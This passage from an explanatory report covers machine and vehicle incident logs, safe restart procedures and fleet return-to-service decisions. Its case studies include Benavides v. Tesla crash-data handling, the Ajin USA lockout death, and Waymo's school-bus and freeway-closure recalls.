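An investigator could learn from these two recorders that a car prompted its driver to take over, got no response and began to stop, but not what the car had detected on the road. The UN rules of June 2026 extend on-board data storage to vehicles without a driver. These rules cover only road vehicles, so the buyer of a warehouse robot has to specify its log in the contract.

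### How logs fail

An event data recorder (EDR) typically saves a record when an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes by at least 8 kilometres per hour within 0.15 seconds. A 2,000-kilogram car that hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 17 metres per second loses only about 2.4 kilometres per hour, so a fatal collision may leave no record. Tesla explains in its vehicle data reports that hitting an object such as a traffic cone doesn't generally produce data linked to the car, and neither does an impact while the car is parked or unoccupied. A stop without a collision won't trigger an EDR.

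**New data overwrite the old.** If a robot keeps only its latest ten minutes of sensor data and continues recording while it waits for help, a crew that arrives after fifteen minutes will find no sensor data from before the stop.

**Clocks disagree.** The warehouse robot has less than a quarter of a second to spare. If the scanner's clock is 0.2 seconds ahead of the brake controller's, a normal delay of 0.3 seconds between detection and braking will appear in the logs as 0.1 seconds, and a dangerous delay of 0.5 seconds will appear as a normal 0.3. The one-second accuracy in Regulation No. 157 is enough to establish who was driving, but a car on a motorway covers 29 metres in one second.

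**The log reproduces the system's own errors.** In the Tempe crash, Uber's software never classified the pedestrian as a person, so an investigator with only its classifications would not have known that one was there. Logged outputs are good evidence of what the software computed, but investigators need video, raw sensor data or people at the scene to establish what was on the road.

**Version records are missing.** Suppose 40 of 100 robots have received an update, and three robots then stop without explanation. If all three have the new version, it is reasonable to suspect the update, because if it had no effect, all three would have it only about 6% of the time. Nobody would notice this pattern without version records.

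If only the manufacturer can read the log, the operator or an injured person must rely on the manufacturer to find the data and hand over all of it. In 2023, California's regulator accused Cruise of withholding part of its crash video. In a lawsuit against it, Tesla said for more than a year that it could not find the most important file.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so McGee remained responsible for the driving. He had pressed the accelerator to get up to 62 mph and was reaching for a dropped phone when the car crossed a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla.

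*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) explains how Tesla normally collects crash data. The car's computer compiles the data into a "snapshot package" and sends it to Tesla's servers, which unpack it and index it by two numbers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. Tesla can use the data to make a video of what the car detected and planned.

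Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation, that the car uploaded its snapshot immediately after the crash. Tesla's servers acknowledged it automatically, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as was standard practice. Two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it. Switching the computer on could start automatic processes, such as software updates, that might destroy the deleted file.

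The plaintiffs began requesting crash data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs. It said it found no snapshot under either index number and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the police. That autumn their experts recovered the whole snapshot, along with proof that Tesla had received it. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, an anonymous hacker known as greentheonly found the key data in a copy of the chip's contents within minutes.

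The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data, misleading the police and trying to destroy evidence. Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but that the evidence did not show that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the data. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) quotes the trial transcript at length, but it alleges deliberate concealment, which the court did not find.

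It is unclear what happened to the copy on Tesla's servers. An Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete it, but Tesla later admitted that it had the data all along. *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial* (Bolado, 2025) reports that jurors also saw a deposition in which a Tesla software engineer could not explain how the data had disappeared or moved. Someone may have deleted the package after the servers had unpacked it, which would have left the separate files in place, but this is a guess.

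### What the recovered data settled

Before the trial, the two sides agreed on much of what had happened, according to the court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning of them and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact, and the car recorded no reason.

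In the video made from the snapshot, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) away. At 62 mph, a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop, so braking immediately would have made the collision much less severe but not quite prevented it. But the plaintiffs said that other logs, which Tesla also produced late, showed the radar detecting the Tahoe from over 350 feet (107 metres), which would have left plenty of room to stop. An investigator with only the video data could reach a different conclusion from one who also had the radar log.

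Neither distance proves that the car should have braked. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that it had limited emergency braking to hazards in the car's own lane to keep the car from braking for nonexistent hazards. The plaintiffs' reconstruction expert never conclusively said that emergency braking should have activated. The two sides also disagreed about whether McGee had disabled emergency braking by pressing the accelerator. An investigator needs the design documents as well as the log to settle questions like these.

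The sides even disagreed about whether McGee's hands were on the wheel. According to Electrek, his victims' lawyer told the jury that the data showed they were off it. Tesla said in its motion that the car detected them on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds. Cars of that model inferred hand contact from the force on the steering wheel, so even an accurate record of that force would not show whether McGee was watching the road.

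In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and made it liable for $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the dispute over the data was irrelevant and had prejudiced the jury. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that Judge Bloom had refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and in July Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) announced a brief supporting the company. Because the jury gave no reasons, nobody can tell how much the verdict depended on the crash data and how much on Tesla's failure to produce it.

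### What logs have let investigators establish

Investigators could not have explained several crashes without logs. In its investigation of the Tempe crash, the NTSB used Uber's data to find a one-second braking delay that no witness could have seen. Field data also revealed the defect behind Waymo's school-bus recall.

Logs can also show that a person caused a crash. In Texas, a Tesla hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the NTSB's finding that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. Even in the Benavides case, Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the recovered data was "amazingly helpful" because it showed that McGee had time to react. Manufacturers therefore have their own reasons to keep good logs.

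An EDR's few entries can be valuable when little else survives. In 2021, a Tesla hit two trees and burned near Coral Gables, Florida, killing both people inside. The NTSB's preliminary report drew on the car's EDR, according to CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Sanctions Tesla For Discovery Violations In Wrongful Death Lawsuit* (2025).

### Designing a log for investigators

Each of the failures described above has a practical remedy.

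| Failure | Design choice | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger never fires | Save data after near misses, unexpected stops, hard braking and remote interventions, and give staff a "save" button | The machine may not detect a near miss, and staff may not see it |
| New data overwrite the old | Lock the record when the machine stops, and copy it to storage the driving software can't erase | Locked records fill the memory unless someone collects them |
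| Clocks disagree | Synchronise all components to one clock and log the remaining error | The error can grow if the time signal fails |
| The log contains the system's mistakes | Keep samples of raw sensor data, or add a separate camera | Files are large, and images raise privacy concerns |
| Versions are missing | Attach software, map, settings and part versions to every record | A mechanic may swap a part without registering it |
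| Only the manufacturer can read the log | Use a documented format, supply a reading tool, and give the operator its own copy | Outsiders still need help to interpret the data |

A second copy protects against loss only if it is independent of the first. The Benavides data existed in two places, but Tesla's software marked the copy in the car for deletion, and Tesla's staff could not find the copy on the company's servers. If the driver, an insurer or a public body had also held a copy, a mistake by Tesla would not have made the evidence unavailable.

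Outside access is also becoming harder. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could no longer extract such data because Tesla had tightened its controls. Tighter controls may protect owners' privacy and prevent tampering, so investigators should have authorised access rather than rely on computers being easy to break into. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can help both sides trust the data. If the machine sends the operator a checksum at the time of the stop, anyone can later recalculate it to see whether the file has changed.

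An operator can test whether it can retrieve records before an accident happens by picking a stop from last month at random, asking the manufacturer for the complete record, and timing the response. If Tesla had regularly tested its archive this way, it might have found that its index could fail to locate a file. After a serious incident, a specialist should copy the computer's memory before anyone switches the computer on.

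### Safety performance indicators

Operators can also use logs to find problems before an accident, by using them for the safety performance indicators that test claims in the safety case. Yang and colleagues say that every condition an operator monitors needs a stated assumption, a signal, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and someone responsible for it.

For the warehouse robot, the assumption to watch is the braking rate, a. With the robot's other figures unchanged, the distance the scanner has to cover is about

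d = 0.93 + 3.5/a

At the tested rate of 1.5 metres per second squared, this gives 3.3 metres. When the rate falls to about 1.15, d reaches 4 metres, the limit of the scanner's range, and the claim that the robot stops in time becomes false. The operator could therefore set the indicator up as follows:

- **Assumption:** the robot brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared on every floor it uses.
- **Signal:** the braking rate in each protective stop.
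- **Threshold:** any reading below 1.3, at which the robot needs about 3.6 metres.
- **Response:** within a minute, limit all robots in that aisle to 1 metre per second and send someone to inspect the floor.
- **Responsible:** the shift supervisor.

At the lower speed, a robot stops in time even if a wet floor has halved its braking rate. The indicator's signal has to come from a motion sensor or the laser scanner, because a locked wheel sliding on water registers as stationary. The indicator gives no reading for an aisle where no robot has braked, so the operator should add a daily brake test there.

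Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, in *Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour*, checked a safety case for driverless quarry haulers against data from simulated Volvo machines. The safety case claimed that loading was safe as long as commands arrived within 50 milliseconds and the vehicle carried them out within 100. When a delay exceeded either limit, they allowed the vehicles more time to slow down and stop, and updated the safety case. The trial shows that software can link operating data to a particular claim, but simulated data can't show whether 50 milliseconds is the right limit for a real quarry.

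### Why few recorded incidents may mean little

Operators often cite a clean record as evidence of safety. Yang and colleagues warn that the absence of recorded harm may instead reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance. The expected number of records is

records = hours × incident rate × probability of detection × probability of reporting

Suppose a robot has one near miss every 500 hours on average. A fleet that runs for 2,000 hours in total should then have about four. If the log's trigger detects 30% of them and staff report half of those, the expected number of records is 0.6. Assuming that near misses happen independently, there is about a 55% chance that the operator will see a perfect record even though people were in danger about four times.

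If near misses happened once every 500 hours on average, 2,000 hours of operation would produce about four. If a better trigger detected 90% of them and the machine reported each one automatically, the expected number of reports would be 3.6, and the chance of having none would be under 3%. An empty record would then be evidence that near misses were rarer than one in 500 hours.

Total operating hours can be misleading as evidence of safety. If the robots run for 1,800 of their 2,000 hours at night in an empty building, only the other 200 hours provide evidence about their safety around people. Even when people are present, a robot may have no near misses because workers have learned to keep out of its way, and this may change when a new employee arrives. The operator should therefore count encounters with people as well as hours.

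Logs record some dangerous events as successes. Yang and colleagues use the term "unsafe success" for a task that a machine completes by breaking a safety limit. A robot that delivers all 1,000 boxes but makes someone jump aside during 20 of the deliveries has a task success rate of 100% and a safe success rate of 98%.

Reporting also depends on people's time and incentives. In San Francisco's December 2025 power cut, busy city staff probably undercounted the blocked streets. If managers rank warehouses by their number of near misses, the site with the best reporting will look the most dangerous, and its staff will learn to report less. An operator can measure underreporting by staging near misses with a dummy and counting how many reach the safety team. If 6 of 20 do, the true number of near misses is probably about three times the recorded number.

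## Restarting one machine after a stop

Once an operator knows why a machine stopped, someone still has to decide whether it may move again. Restarting has its own danger because people approach a stopped machine. They reach into it or kneel beside it to clean a sensor, and they don't expect it to move.

### Reset and start

Suppose a worker steps through the light curtain of a factory robot's cell to pick up a fallen part. The robot stops, and the safety controller latches the stop, keeping the robot stopped even after the worker has left. Someone then checks that the whole cell is empty and presses a reset button. The reset lets the robot accept a start command but doesn't move it. The robot moves only when someone gives that command on a separate control.

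The separation keeps a person who only wants to silence an alarm from setting the robot moving by accident. Ding and colleagues trace this "no automatic restart" principle to ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1. Their humanoid stayed latched after each stop until an operator acknowledged the stop.

ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, requires the reset button to be outside the danger zone, in a place with a good view of the zone. If a robot cell has blind corners, designers can add a second button at its far end. Whoever restarts the robot must then walk in past the blind corners, press that button, walk out and press the outer one within a set time.

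### When a machine may resume by itself

A warehouse robot would be impractical if it needed a manual reset whenever someone crossed its path. The EU's Machinery Directive therefore lets a machine in automatic mode restart without human intervention, provided that this doesn't create a hazardous situation. Emergency stops always need a manual reset, so in practice this applies only to some protective stops.

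Whether a machine can restart automatically after a stop depends mainly on whether its safeguard can detect people for as long as they are in danger. A mobile robot's scanner continuously monitors the floor ahead, so the robot can drive on once the person has gone. A light curtain across the entrance to a cell detects people only while they are in the beams. A person who has walked through is inside the cell but no longer detected, so this stop has to latch until it is manually reset.

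Automatic resumption also needs a delay. Suppose a scanner takes ten readings a second and misses a person standing in front of it in 2% of them. A robot that restarts at the first clear reading would set off towards that person after about five seconds on average. If it needs 20 clear readings in a row, random misses will almost never cause a restart. This delays the robot by only two seconds, whereas waiting for repeated readings before braking would use up the safety margin. The delay doesn't help if the scanner misses the person every time, for example because they are lying below its beam.

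### Lockout and tagout

A reset protects a repair worker only as long as nobody else presses the button. Repairs therefore call for lockout, in which workers cut off the machine's energy and each puts a personal padlock on the switch or valve that would restore it. The machine can't restart until every worker has come out and removed their lock. Workers also have to release stored energy, such as compressed air or the weight of a raised arm, and check that no energy remains. Tagout uses a warning label instead of a lock, so it works only if everyone obeys it.

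Under the US lockout rule, push buttons, selector switches and similar control devices don't count as ways of isolating energy. By the same logic, an app that disables a mobile robot's autonomy isn't a lockout. A repair worker needs something physical to lock, such as a battery disconnect switch.

Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, died because nobody used the locks meant to hold open the gate to the robots. She had worked for about three months at Ajin USA, a car parts manufacturer in Cusseta, Alabama. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Decision and Order* describes the company's written procedure. Workers had to put the robots on hold, switch them to manual mode, and open the gate, whose interlock disabled the robots. Each person who entered also had to hang a personal lock on the gate so that it couldn't close.

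On 18 June 2016 a sensor fault stopped a machine in one of the cells. Welding dust often settled on such sensors, and workers wiped it off by hand. They could reach some sensors from the front of a cell, where a light curtain protected them, but this one was further in. Several people entered, including two supervisors, and none of them placed a lock. Elsea followed them in. Within seconds, while she stood a foot and a half from her supervisor, a robot started and its arm crushed her against another machine. She died the next day.

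A robot that is waiting for a sensor signal may move as soon as someone clears the sensor, so the repair itself can restart the robot. That may have happened here. Whatever the trigger was, Ajin admitted in its plea agreement that the machinery couldn't have started if the workers had followed the lockout procedure.

The company had known for at least 20 months that workers often entered cells without locking out. In October 2014 a general manager warned in an email that some managers condoned the practice. The safety manager wrote in November 2015 that management had not addressed the problem, and in May 2016 that nobody was strictly enforcing compliance. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, a security camera recorded workers entering cells without locking out at least five times in front of supervisors in the 15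 minutes before the accident, and supervisors doing so themselves twice.

Yet an inspector from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, had walked through the plant with its managers that March and seen nobody break the lockout rules. A visit like that is weak evidence of what happens on an ordinary Saturday when the line has stopped.

Ajin pleaded guilty in 2020 to a wilful violation of the lockout standard. The court fined the company $500,000, the legal maximum, and ordered $1 million in restitution to Elsea's estate and three years' probation under an outside auditor, with weekly inspections. In the civil case, U.S. Department of Labor (2016) announced 23 violations. OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023) gives the number as 51 because it counts the parts of grouped violations separately. In February 2023 a judge upheld most of the violations, with penalties of more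 than $1.3 million of the $2.5 million the government had proposed.

A death in December 2024 shows the danger of relying on the reset alone. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, a short account on a workplace safety site, describes an 18-year-old who entered a robot enclosure to clean a sensor. The entrance sensors stopped the robot as intended, but a coworker who didn't know he was still inside reset it from the control panel. A personal lock would have protected him even if the coworker couldn't see him.

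### When nobody is on site

A remote operator who restarts a delivery robot can't walk round it first, and a robot that restarts itself has only its own sensors. Both still have to confirm everything a careful person on the spot would check.

Whoever restarts the machine needs to know that people will be clear of it when it starts to move, which may be several seconds after the check. Suppose a remote operator studies the camera picture for three seconds, and the picture and the command together take another second to travel. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 6.4 metres in that time, so seeing 5 metres of empty pavement around the robot isn't enough. The permission to restart should expire after a few seconds, and the robot's own scanner should be able to overrule it. The Machinery Directive also requires a warning signal if the operator can't see the danger zone and the controls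 can't detect people in it. After the signal, people in the zone must have time to get away or prevent the start.

The machine also needs a valid estimate of its position and heading. If a crew pushed the robot out of a doorway while its power was off, its software may still place it in the doorway. A heading error of 5 degrees puts a robot almost 0.9 metres to one side after 10 metres, which is enough to take it off many pavements. Before moving, the robot should match what its sensors detect against several fixed landmarks on its map.

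Showing that the fault has gone is harder. Suppose a loose connector causes a stop once every ten hours of running, on average. The machine would pass a half-hour test drive 95% of the time with the connector still loose. The operator would need about 30 hours without a stop to claim, with 95% confidence, that the fault now occurs less often than before. It is usually quicker to find the cause in the log and reproduce the fault, for example by shaking the suspect cable.

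Finally, the robot must be running approved software. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, states that new versions of a model need validation before release, and that a release doesn't by itself activate the model on any robot. A list of released versions therefore doesn't show which one a particular robot is running. The operator has to read the version from the robot, and do so after the last reboot, because many systems install pending updates at startup.

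### Why a reboot is not a recovery

Rebooting returns a program to a known state, but it leaves the machine and its surroundings as they were. Gao and colleagues point out that a failure can leave a robot in a position from which it can't continue its original plan. Suppose a warehouse robot freezes while lifting a box onto a shelf. After the reboot, its software assumes the arm is folded and the gripper is empty. If the robot's first action is to fold the arm, it may pull the box off the shelf onto someone's head.

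The software should therefore measure the machine's state before it moves anything. Joint sensors can give the position of the arm, and a force sensor can show that the arm is carrying a weight. However, a closed gripper doesn't prove that the robot has a firm hold on the box. If the measurements don't match a state from which the robot has a tested way to continue, a person needs to support or remove the load before the robot moves.

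A reboot can also erase safety-relevant information. The robot may have detected a worker crouching behind it ten seconds before it froze, but it has no record of this after the reboot. If the latched stop is stored only in ordinary memory, switching the robot off and on clears the stop without any checks, and staff in a hurry will soon discover this. The latch should therefore survive a loss of power.

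### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, and stay stopped, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped or slowed for such buses but set off again too early.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the regulator, NHTSA, explains the error. Waymo's software had a function to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. This function could treat a car waiting for a school bus as impeding the bus and needing to move on. It had not caused this problem before August, when Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The new predictions led the software to wrongly classify waiting cars as being in the way.

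| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the software with the new prediction method. |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly. |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and proceeds before the stop arm retracts. |
| 25 September | A car receives the first of 12 citations that Waymo links to the error. |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events, find the error and write a fix. |
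| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release the fix outside the normal schedule. |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs it in stages on all affected cars. The last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November. |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall. |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 driving systems. |

As with the flooded road, a test that ended with the car's first response would have missed the error, which was in the condition for moving again. The car should have moved only once the bus had switched off its lights and retracted its arm, but the software let a function for avoiding an obstruction release the stop. After the fix, avoiding an obstruction no longer outweighs remaining stationary for the bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the original problem as a failure to "stop and remain stopped",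 and Waymo needed to test that the car would do both.

Waymo reported no collisions and noted that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That gives people some protection, but less than if the cars stayed stopped. A car travelling at 20 mph needs about 8 metres to stop, even if it reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes hard, and a bus can hide a child until the child is closer than that.

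### Violations after the fix

In a letter of 20 November 2025, the Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week, compared with Waymo's 12 citations. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. The installation took until 17 November, so some of the cars involved in those five may not have had the fix yet.

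Later cases don't have this explanation. According to Claims Journal (2025), the district told Reuters that on 1 December a car passed a bus that was loading children. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school, and said that Waymo refused. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, reported that the total had reached 24 by mid-January. School Transportation News also describes further violations after Waymo held a joint test with seven school buses.

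Five more violations in eight weeks is a lower rate than before, but holidays left only five and a half school weeks in that period. At the old rate, those school weeks would have produced about eight violations. Even at that rate, five or fewer would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so these figures can't show whether the fix helped.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether the fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents that the regulator had identified came after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The rate of incidents could still have fallen, because the software with the error was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete. If NHTSA's count covers the 36 or so school weeks that followed, equal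 numbers before and after would mean that the weekly rate had fallen by three-quarters. The total is confidential, so outsiders can't work out the rate. The count does show that cars with the fix still passed stopped buses. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), but a citation requires someone to record the violation and report it.

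### A remote assistant's wrong answer

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an incident in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped on an undivided street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in another lane.

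The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended. The driver behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and it later added a 25 March violation to the same investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

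This car, like those at San Francisco's dark traffic lights, was waiting for an answer and drove off when it got one, so the "No" was both a reset and a start command. Waymo says that a remote assistant can't move a stopped car and that only its Event Response Team in the United States can, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). That is accurate about who controls the steering and brakes, but a remote assistant's answer can still set a waiting car moving. An operator should therefore judge such answers by the standard for a reset button, which includes a good view of the danger zone.

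A second check would reduce the number of cars that wrongly drive past. Suppose cars ask this question at 1,000 stopped buses and assistants wrongly answer "No" 1% of the time. On average, ten cars would drive past. If each car also had to confirm that the lights were off and the arm retracted, and got this wrong one time in 20, the average would fall to 0.5. The real benefit would be smaller, because the car asks when its own view is poor, and the assistant relies on the same cameras. Under a simpler rule, no single answer could release a car stopped for a possible school bus. The car would wait until the bus moved off, and after a few minutes a second assistant would take over in case the bus had broken down. Most bus stops are short, so the rule would add little delay.

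### Evidence for a restart claim

An operator who claims that a machine restarts safely has to support each of the conditions below separately.

| Condition | Evidence | Common defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The cause of the stop has gone | A diagnosis from the log, and a test that reproduces the original conditions | The fault is intermittent, and the reboot only cleared the warning |
| Nobody is in danger | A direct view, personal locks, or sensors that cover the whole danger zone up to the moment of starting | Someone is in a blind spot or walks in after the check |
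| The machine's estimate of its position and load is right | A match with fixed landmarks, and measurements of the arm and load | A crew moved the machine while its power was off |
| The software and settings are the approved ones | Versions read from the machine after its last reboot | An update installed itself at start-up |
| Nothing else can release the stop | Tests that keep the cause present while other functions are active | Another function, a remote answer or a power cycle overrides the stop |

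Written procedures are poor evidence that people follow them, as Ajin's seven-step instructions with photographs show. Observation is better evidence, but most audits include too little of it. If workers skip the lock on one entry in five, an auditor who watches five entries has a 33% chance of seeing no violation, even if the workers behave as they normally do. Recorded video of randomly chosen entries gives a less biased estimate. A manager can also hide a dummy in the blind corner of a cell and count how often staff find it before they press reset. Staff would have to find it 59 times in a row to support a claim, with 95% confidence, that they find it at least 95% of the time.

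The same method works for remote assistants. A company can mix recorded scenes with known answers into the assistants' normal queue of requests, without sending their responses to a real car. The scenes should include low sun, a partly hidden stop arm and other drivers ignoring the bus, because error rates in easy cases are a poor guide to those in hard ones. Tests of the car itself should keep the bus in place for much longer than usual, with traffic building up behind the car, since a car that stays stopped for ten seconds may not stay stopped for two minutes.

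## Returning a fleet to service after a defect

The checks before restarting one machine cover that machine and the people near it, but a defect in shared software requires a decision about the whole fleet, including vehicles that have shown no problem. The operator suspends the activity in which the defect appeared, such as freeway driving, and must later justify returning the fleet to service, which means resuming that activity. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April, May and November 2026, and after each of the first two restrictions its cars returned to freeways and entered closed lanes again.

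### What an operator has to show

Suppose a warehouse has 100 robots, and three of them drive through the chain that staff hang across the edge of the loading dock. The operator bars all 100 from the dock. Before letting them back, the operator has to show that it understands the cause, that the fix removes that cause, that nothing else got worse, that every robot has the fix, and that it can roll back the release.

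Suppose the engineers conclude that the software discards very thin objects as sensor noise. If they are right, then in replays of all three incidents the robot should drive through the chain when running the old software, and should stop once they turn the noise filter off. If one robot detected the chain and drove on anyway, the filter doesn't explain that incident, and the engineers still have to find a second fault.

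Engineers who have studied three incidents for a month will produce software that handles those three. A better test of the fix uses different cases, such as a chain at another height, a rope, or poor light, and someone outside the team should choose them.

A robot fixed so that it no longer ignores thin objects may brake for loose packing tape and be hit by the forklift behind it. Waymo's school-bus error also began as a side effect of a change to a different part of the software. The operator therefore has to rerun the tests that support the rest of the safety case and compare the number of unnecessary stops before and after the fix.

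Some robots may have been switched off during the update. If three of the 100 missed it, and all robots dock equally often, those three will together make about six of the fleet's 200 daily dock visits with the old software.

To reverse the release, the operator has to be able to bar the robots from the dock again, because reinstalling the old software would bring the fault back. The order has to work for a robot that is already on the dock. The operator should also decide beforehand what triggers the order, because a manager who has just told customers that the dock is open is badly placed to judge how many incidents are too many.

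### Waymo's spring suspensions

Waymo described its first freeway entries of the year in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA and amended on 2 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car in Phoenix drives past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. |
| 19 April | Five more cars in Phoenix do the same. |
| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews the entries and restricts freeway driving until the company has put operational measures in place. |
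| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction. |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again, this time until Waymo has found and addressed the root causes. |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board, which had asked for more information a week earlier, decides on a recall of 3,871 driving systems. |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to install new software. |
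| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway operations. |
| 29 June | Every car capable of driverless operation has the new software. |

The measures that followed the Phoenix entries included better awareness of freeway closures. They may have worked well for closures Waymo knew about in advance. But the seven cars in May were already on the freeway and crossed a line of cones because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The earlier explanation, based on six entries in one city, had not covered these causes.

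The June fix was broader. The new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them above other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that enters one anyway.

The new ranking may have side effects. A car that would previously have crossed the cones to avoid a hazard in its lane may now stay in that lane. A car that slows whenever it detects possible road works will sometimes slow unnecessarily in traffic moving at 65 mph. Waymo may have tested for both, but its filing includes no test results.

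Waymo resumed freeway driving four days before the last car had the update. This is harmless if Waymo let only updated cars onto freeways. It could have done so because it knows each car's software version, but the filing doesn't state whether it did.

The date of 25 June also seems to conflict with the news coverage. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July, and Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, writes that Waymo brought freeway rides back gradually from late July. Most likely, "freeway operations" in the filing includes cars without paying passengers, and Waymo ran such cars for about a month before it offered rides again. This is an inference, and a very small passenger service in June would also fit the dates.

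### The autumn entries and California's restriction

Cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which draws on Waymo's next recall filing. On 6 November, three days before the last three entries, Waymo had updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing as quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Cones marked the lanes as closed in those last three cases.

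The California DMV based its case on two events. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. These are probably three of the eight, although the published accounts don't match them up. The next day a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, an officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it.

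On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones, despite the corrective measures that followed the May entries (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). On 17 November Waymo announced that it had stopped freeway operations across the country (CNA, *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban*, 2026). The pause affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

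Two days later, Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes without a finished remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The recall covers 4,488 vehicles and includes Waymo's sixth-generation system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. Evidence that a fix works on one generation doesn't automatically apply to another with different sensors or computers. On 30 November, Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) still described the freeway service as paused.

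In spring, Waymo's committee restricted freeway driving within a day of each large group of entries into active closures. No similar restriction appears in the published accounts for October, when entries began again after a fix that was supposed to prevent them. Perhaps each October entry looked minor on its own. A rule set in June could have required taking the fleet off freeways after any entry until engineers had explained it. Waymo would then not have had to judge how serious each entry was.

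### Release by the company or by a regulator

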